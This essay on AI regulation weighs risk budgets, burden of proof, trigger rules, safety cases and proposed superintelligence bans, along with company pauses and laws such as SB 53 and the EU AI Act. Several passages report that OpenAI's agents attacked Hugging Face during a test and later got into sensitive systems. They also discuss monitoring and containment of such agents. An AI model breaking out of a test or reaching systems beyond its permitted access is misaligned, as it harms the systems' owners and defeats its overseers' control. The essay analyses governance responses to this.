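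Suppose a regulator requires precautions for any AI model release that has at least a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. Companies make a hundred releases, each with an independent 0.1% chance. None reaches the threshold, so the regulator never requires precautions. But the probability that at least one release causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%.

Vredenburgh applies Thoma's argument to AI. A regulator who looks at a single release sees a tiny risk and a large benefit, so applying the precautionary principle may even lead her to allow it. If she looks at all hundred releases together, applying the same principle leads her to be careful. The principle doesn't specify which scope is right. Vredenburgh expects politicians to choose a narrow one, given how they have dealt with climate change.

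The problem comes from treating small risks as if they were zero. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* explains why defenders of precaution are tempted to do this. Most of them accept some trade-offs between catastrophic risk and ordinary benefits, so they seem to need either a rule for overlooking small differences in risk or a threshold below which the principle doesn't apply. Ordinary expected value calculations don't ignore small risks. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 1,000,000, a 0.1% risk of it is an expected loss of 1,000, which outweighs a release's benefits of 500. A hundred such releases bring benefits of at most 50,000 and an expected loss of about 95,000, so the verdict is the same whether the releases are judged singly or together. But a regulator needs a reasonably good estimate of each small risk to use this method.

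She could instead set a budget for total risk, like the 1% cap on training runs in the discussion of ruin. If it covered all frontier releases over the next ten years, ten releases at 0.1% would use up almost the whole budget, and an eleventh would exceed it. A company couldn't get around the rule by splitting one release into ten small updates, since together they would use up the same amount.

Thoma's argument shows how a company will press the regulator to exceed the 1% budget. After ten safe releases, the company will point out that those risks are in the past. The eleventh adds only 0.1%, which the regulator has already accepted ten times. If the regulator chose 1% because it was a round number, it's hard to explain why 1.1% would be intolerable, and she could make the same exception for the twelfth release.

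She has a partial answer. Drivers accept a speed limit of 70, even though 71 is hardly more dangerous, because a limit would be useless if it changed whenever someone asked. A fixed budget would also encourage her to approve the most valuable releases first, so the eleventh would probably be worth less than the tenth. But if all the releases are equally valuable and equally risky, then either each is worth its risk or none is, so it makes little sense to allow ten and forbid the rest.

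She also still has to decide what period and which governments the budget covers. If she renews the 1% every year, the total risk over a century is about 63%. If five governments each allow 1%, the total is about 5%. She needs a risk estimate for each release too. Nobody can currently measure the difference between a 0.1% risk and a 0.01% risk, but a company that persuades her its risk is the lower figure can make about 100 releases instead of ten.

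A budget is still better than approving each release separately, because it makes someone keep track of the total. It works best for decisive risks that each release adds independently. With accumulative risks, a hundred AI systems might each be harmless but together leave banks and power grids open to the same failure. The regulator would miss that danger if she only added up the risks of individual releases. Vredenburgh suggests testing how well whole systems withstand shocks, as central banks have done with stress tests since the financial crisis.

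## Which precautions would be proportionate, and who should bear the burden of proof?

Even with a risk budget, a regulator has to decide what to do when neither she nor the company can prove how risky a release is. Whichever side loses in that situation bears the burden of proof.

### Who has to convince whom?

The Wingspread Statement placed the burden on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public". This was a reaction against the usual arrangement. In a text published by California's environmental agency, CalEPA (2016), advocates of precaution complain that the public had to prove the danger, while companies and their products were "innocent until proven guilty". Price takes a similar view of AI. He thinks anyone who wants to set aside existential risk, even an expert, must meet an exceedingly high standard. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden on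 the other side, arguing that people who want a government to restrict freedom must justify their estimates of the danger.

The burden of proof matters only when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose a regulator tests 100 models. The tests show that 30 are safe and 10 are dangerous, but are inconclusive for the other 60, three of which are in fact dangerous. If developers must prove safety, the regulator blocks all 60, including 57 harmless models. If the regulator must prove danger, all 60 are released, including the three dangerous ones. Putting the burden on developers is better if releasing a dangerous model is more than 19 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. If better tests left only ten models in doubt, the burden of proof would matter much less.

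Where each side places the burden of proof depends on which mistake it considers worse. Price thinks it is far worse to dismiss a real existential risk than to worry about an unreal one. He accepts that the burden can fall the other way, as it does in criminal trials, where prosecutors bear it because convicting an innocent person is so bad. Narayanan and Kapoor are more concerned about governments restricting people without good reason.

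They also disagree less than they seem to, because Price is asking when we may ignore a risk, while Narayanan and Kapoor are asking when a government may restrict what people do. In the earlier example with a range of estimates, even the sceptics' figure justified funding research, and it would also justify safety tests if the bar for those were, say, 0.05%. Anyone who opposes either needs new evidence that the danger is smaller still. The range didn't settle whether to halt training, so we could ask opponents to show that the danger is below the bar for a halt, or supporters to show that it's above. There's a better case for putting the burden on supporters, because a halt takes away more freedom and could cause a catastrophe of its own.

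Another reason to make developers produce evidence is that they already have most of it and can share it more easily than outsiders can get it. This is true however dangerous AI is. It is a good argument for making companies test their models and share the results, but not for making them prove that nothing could go wrong.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan suggest a sliding scale for how much justification a measure needs. They accept that precaution is sometimes warranted, but want a stronger justification for a measure that acts on undemonstrated harms, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. An emergency order that stops a company from releasing a model because criminals might misuse it would do all three.

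That scale is sensible, but it supports more regulation than they might like. OpenAI's own agents, not a criminal misusing a model, carried out the July attack on Hugging Face during an OpenAI test. A law on how companies contain their agents would therefore restrict the party responsible and respond to a harm that has already happened.

### What the main proposals would need

A proportionate precaution fits the plausibility and severity of the harm it is meant to prevent, without creating comparable harm itself. The proposals for AI differ greatly in their downsides, how easily governments could undo them and how much evidence it would take to justify them.

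| Measure | Main cost | Can people undo it? | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resilience | Public money and staff | Mostly | That the harm could happen, whether or not AI causes it |
| Rules with a trigger | Little until a model reaches the trigger | Yes | A test that shows when a model has reached it |
| Proof of safety before proceeding | Delays to every large project | Yes, though rivals may catch up meanwhile | The developer's evidence that its project is safe enough |
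| Prohibition | Lost benefits, enforcement and possible conflict | On paper, but restarting may be hard | That the danger is high and milder measures wouldn't do |

### Preparing for harm from any source

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, a society's ability to take a shock and keep working. Their "no regret" policies, which should help however AI turns out, include early-warning systems, whistleblower protection, mandatory reporting of harmful incidents and more technical expertise in government.

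A terrorist who gets instructions for a virus from an AI model still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so a government could make an attack harder by requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders. Suppose the yearly chance of a serious attack is 0.5% without AI, AI adds between 0 and 0.5 percentage points, and screening prevents half of all attacks. Screening then lowers the risk by 0.5 points if AI adds the most and by 0.25 points if AI adds nothing, so someone who thinks the danger from AI is imaginary could still support it.

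Narayanan and Kapoor also make a riskier recommendation, that governments promote competition, partly by encouraging companies to release models that anyone can download. This would give defenders better tools and stop a few companies from controlling the technology. But they admit that the policy might make a superintelligent system harder to control, and they recommend pursuing the policy cautiously for now. Companies can't take back a model once people have downloaded it, so this policy needs much better evidence than a whistleblower law does.

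Resilience also works only if people survive the shock. Narayanan and Kapoor call a catastrophe caused by an AI system with the wrong goals by far the most speculative danger they discuss. They call a risk speculative when we don't know whether the true risk is zero and further research could tell us. Their example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question.

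Research is clearly the right response to a risk of this kind, but AI companies keep building stronger systems while researchers study the existing ones. An asteroid, by contrast, approaches at the same speed however long astronomers take to measure it. If AI development outpaces the research, a government may have to slow development to benefit from what researchers learn.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people won't trust a system with important decisions until it has proved reliable in less important work, so dangerous faults would appear early and developers would fix them. That's true of most business software. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had trusted them with anything. If a system can break out of a test, testing it can itself be dangerous.

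The essay *AI is not normal technology* objects that AI's effects could arrive gradually without AI being like earlier technologies. But it accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right, because a country facing an abnormal technology can't let its defences fall behind. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, also recommends building government capacity that would be useful in a broad range of futures, because nobody knows what the most powerful systems will be able to do. A government doesn't have to decide whose expectations are right before it starts on measures that all of them support.

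Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US government has done little to build resilience, because this requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies. A plan to protect hospitals from hackers prevents no harm until it is funded and carried out, even if it would cause few regrets.

### Rules with a trigger

A government or company can also decide in advance what it will do if a model becomes dangerous enough. People who disagree about how likely that is can still agree on the rule. Suppose a set of safeguards would cost 100, and the rule requires them only once a model can help an amateur make a virus. A sceptic who thinks there's a 1% chance of this in the next year expects the rule to cost 1. A pessimist who puts the chance at 50% expects it to cost 50, but she also thinks the safeguards may well be needed.

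Leading AI companies began adopting frontier safety policies in 2023, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve of them. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards called ASL-3, though it hadn't yet determined whether the model needed them. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* explains that the company's policy required these safeguards if a model had reached a certain capability threshold, or if the company hadn't established that the model was far enough below it. The burden of proof was therefore on anyone at Anthropic who wanted weaker safeguards.

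Anthropic's safeguards for the model are a good example of a proportionate precaution. The limits on its answers applied only to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and mainly blocked long sequences of instructions rather than single facts that anyone could look up. Anthropic also introduced more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model, including a limit on how fast data could leave its systems, since a thief would need to move an enormous file. The company expected to block some innocent questions by mistake, but a needless refusal does a chemistry student far less harm than a successful weapon would cause. It could also relax the safeguards if it later found they weren't necessary.

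OpenAI has taken similar precautions. In December 2025, it was planning as though each new model could pose a "High" risk (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk*). When it launched the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex two months later, it applied its safeguards for "High" cyber risk as a precaution.

These rules depend on the quality of the tests that trigger them, and a company can change a rule it sets for itself. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and that under the new policy it wouldn't pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

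There's a reasonable argument for the change, since a careful company that stops may hand the lead to a careless one. But suppose two leading companies each promise to pause only if they are well ahead. If they are level, neither pauses, even if both would prefer that both did. Companies are also most tempted to cut corners when the race is close. For a trigger to work in a close race, it must bind all the leading companies, through a law or an agreement between them.

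### Proving safety before going on

In other dangerous industries, companies write a *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The developer has the burden of proof, but has to show acceptable safety rather than certainty.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposes extending the idea from deployment to training. It argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. (In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well.) Ideally these documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". It doubts that anyone can yet make safety cases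 for AI as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge each time models improve.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on a Chinese business-news site, gives the details. The training team would have to explain how it prevents bad behaviour and how it contains and monitors the model. Another employee would then write a dissenting report looking for flaws in the team's argument, and the team would have to respond. The head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist could each veto the training run. If nobody acknowledged an important safety alert in time, training would stop automatically.

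Giving each of three reviewers a veto makes it more likely that someone stops a dangerous run, but also that someone stops a safe one. Suppose each reviewer would spot a dangerous run half the time and wrongly reject a safe run 10% of the time. If they judge independently, together they stop 87.5% of dangerous runs and about 27% of safe ones. Real reviewers would catch fewer dangerous runs because they read the same documents and may miss the same things. The dissenting report helps by giving them another source.

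The people with vetoes also work for the company, and a delay may hurt its business. OpenAI's guidelines partly deal with this by giving auditors enough access to check the argument, and by making senior managers' performance reviews depend on safety. But a property developer whose managers' bonuses depended on safety would still need an outside inspector to approve its wiring. For a safety case to count as proof to anyone else, someone outside the company needs the power to reject it.

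In a statement on UN meetings, Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, called for government licensing regimes that force companies to "guarantee" that their systems are controllable and safe, both before development and before release (Aguirre, 2026). Licensing is reasonable, but nobody can guarantee how an unbuilt system will behave, so requiring a literal guarantee would amount to a ban. If officials instead asked for an acceptable safety case, they could approve a modest step and demand much more for a large one.

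### A ban until scientists agree

Some supporters of restrictions would prefer an open ban. In October 2025, a coalition of AI researchers, Nobel laureates, politicians and religious leaders called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. According to Hunt's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, they wanted work to stop until there was strong public support and a scientific consensus that it could proceed safely and controllably.

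Requiring a consensus before lifting the ban on superintelligence puts the burden of proof on the people who want to build it, and sets a very high standard. Surveys of AI researchers suggest that such a consensus is a long way off, and Narayanan and Kapoor think evidence is unlikely to settle experts' disagreements about AI. The ban could therefore be permanent, like a pause that lasts until the disputes end, unless its supporters named weaker evidence that would be enough to lift it.

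Andrea Miotti, founder of the non-profit ControlAI, argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* (September 2026) that slowing down would not reduce the danger, because companies would still eventually reach superintelligence. He wants countries to ban superintelligence at home, make agreements with each other and use control over advanced chips to check that nobody cheats. Under his proposal, other AI could continue, including systems for science and defence.

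He goes too far in saying that slowing down would do nothing, because a delay lowers the danger if safety research advances in the meantime, as in Bostrom's model.

A ban limited to superintelligence is much more proportionate than a ban on all frontier models, but it is harder to apply. Miotti defines superintelligence as fully autonomous systems that are powerful enough to outcompete humanity and that no human can control. Any company accused of building one will say that its system is controllable, and an inspector will have to decide whether to believe it before the system is finished. This reopens the dispute over who bears the burden of proof, now about whether the ban covers a particular project. A workable law would need a test that inspectors can apply to unfinished systems, and that test would almost certainly ban some harmless ones.

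In June, Miotti argued in Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that a ban is enforceable now because one Taiwanese company makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, one Dutch company makes the machines for producing them, and satellites can see the data centres. As algorithms and chips improve, he says, the resources needed to build superintelligence may become too small to monitor, so governments that wait may lose the chance to enforce a ban.

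Narayanan and Kapoor draw the opposite conclusion from the same fact, that powerful AI keeps getting cheaper to build. They expect any ban to need increasingly harsh enforcement, and they expect a society that relied on it to be badly unprepared when it failed. Both arguments have some force. Together they support tracking advanced chips now, since that keeps a later ban possible without committing anyone to it. They also suggest that a ban might provide several years of safety rather than permanent safety, so its value would depend on what people did with the time.

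Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti, warns that limits on AI might block the tools we need against pandemics or asteroids, and recommends government standards and testing instead. The warning applies less to Miotti's narrow ban than to a broad one, because researchers could still use specialised AI to design vaccines. The reply also claims that AI seems much more likely to save humanity than to destroy it. Even if that's true, precautions can still be justified, just as a surgeon should wash her hands even though she is much more likely to save a patient than kill one.

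So far, governments have not accepted the case for a ban. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reports bills against superintelligence in the United States and the United Kingdom. According to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, more than 70 British MPs and peers asked the prime minister to support the British bill, but the government replied that it wasn't the right approach.

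### How lawmakers handled missing evidence

California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest AI models to write safety plans, be able to shut the models down, and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or comparable damage. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that many of the bill's academic opponents thought the government was exceeding its authority, because the reasons for the bill would convince only people who already shared its premises.

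Governor Gavin Newsom gave different reasons in his veto message of September 2024. He agreed that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill covered models according to how much money and computing power developers had spent on them, when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied regardless of whether anyone was using a model for something risky, and he wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do. So the veto doesn't support a general rule of waiting for proof. In the threshold formula's terms, Newsom's complaint was mostly about e, the share of the harm that the bill would avert.

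A year later he signed SB 53, which requires developers to disclose information rather than prove safety. According to Aesop Academy (2026), large developers must publish a yearly account of how they identify, reduce and manage catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state. OpenAI (2026) published its account in May and noted that some of its internal practices go beyond what the law requires. SB 53 might not prevent the company from abandoning those extra practices.

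The European Union's AI Act explicitly places a burden of proof on developers. If a developer trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ calculations, the law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The developer may try to show that its model is an exception.

This is a good way to handle missing evidence because regulators don't have to prove that a particular model is dangerous, and the developer can contest the presumption if it is wrong. Computing power is a crude measure, as Newsom said, but that matters much less when passing 10²⁵ calculations mainly leads to required tests than it would if it led to a ban.

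Laws that rely on reports also have to cover the right incidents. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* uses the Hugging Face attack to show that similar incidents could go unreported under the European duty to report unless regulators interpret that duty in light of its purpose. California's law has a similar gap. It counts the loss of control of a model as a critical incident only if someone dies or is injured, which did not happen in July. A government that postpones stricter rules until it has more evidence should at least require companies to report break-ins by their own agents.

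### When companies stopped

In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on models meant for release for two weeks while it improved security and monitoring. It also put its largest planned training run on hold until it had more evidence that its models would behave as intended, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The company was responding to the attack on Hugging Face and to early signs that its next model, Astra, might reach OpenAI's "Critical" level for hacking.

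OpenAI paused in response to the attack, but the pause was a precaution against what Astra might do, because OpenAI acted before it knew whether the model had reached that level. The new security requirements caused significant costs and delays, but the pause was narrow and easy to reverse, and OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. The restart is some evidence against the fear that a pause will never end, though we can't learn much about a ten-year worldwide halt from a few weeks at one company.

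OpenAI also adopted a rule that puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue an activity. When its monitors flag a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This makes sense even if most alarms are false, because stopping one experiment for an afternoon does little damage. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers, which is a real expense but a modest one for preventing a repeat of what happened in July.

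In late September, OpenAI again paused training of its latest models after further reports of agents getting into sensitive systems and behaving unexpectedly (杨, 2026, *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*). It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. By November, the company was describing such pauses as part of how it worked. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it now uses safety cases, requires a safety review before a model leaves research for internal use and another before public release, and trains frontier models without live internet access. It admits that these requirements slow its releases.

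These are sensible precautions, but OpenAI decided when to stop, what evidence to collect and when that evidence was good enough. In September, it had asked for mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). The Irish Times' *'I told you so' will be too late* notes the natural suspicion that AI companies want a cosy cartel with regulators on their side, but points out that we rightly regulate banks, drug makers and nuclear power anyway. Lawmakers can guard against a cartel by exempting small firms from the most expensive duties. SB 53, for example, applies its heaviest requirements only to frontier developers with yearly revenues above $500 million.

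Political pressure has continued to grow. By late November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, had warned that people could lose control of AI that improves itself, and Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari had called for an urgent pause and a ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

OpenAI has since proposed that the leading companies share a series of thresholds, at each of which a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before going further. ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants the first check to measure how well people can monitor a model. Shared thresholds would help with the problem that Anthropic's change of policy exposed, since a company that stopped would know that its rivals had to meet the same standard. But the proposal leaves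 open where the first threshold should be and what a company must do to pass it, and those details will determine whether it restricts anyone.
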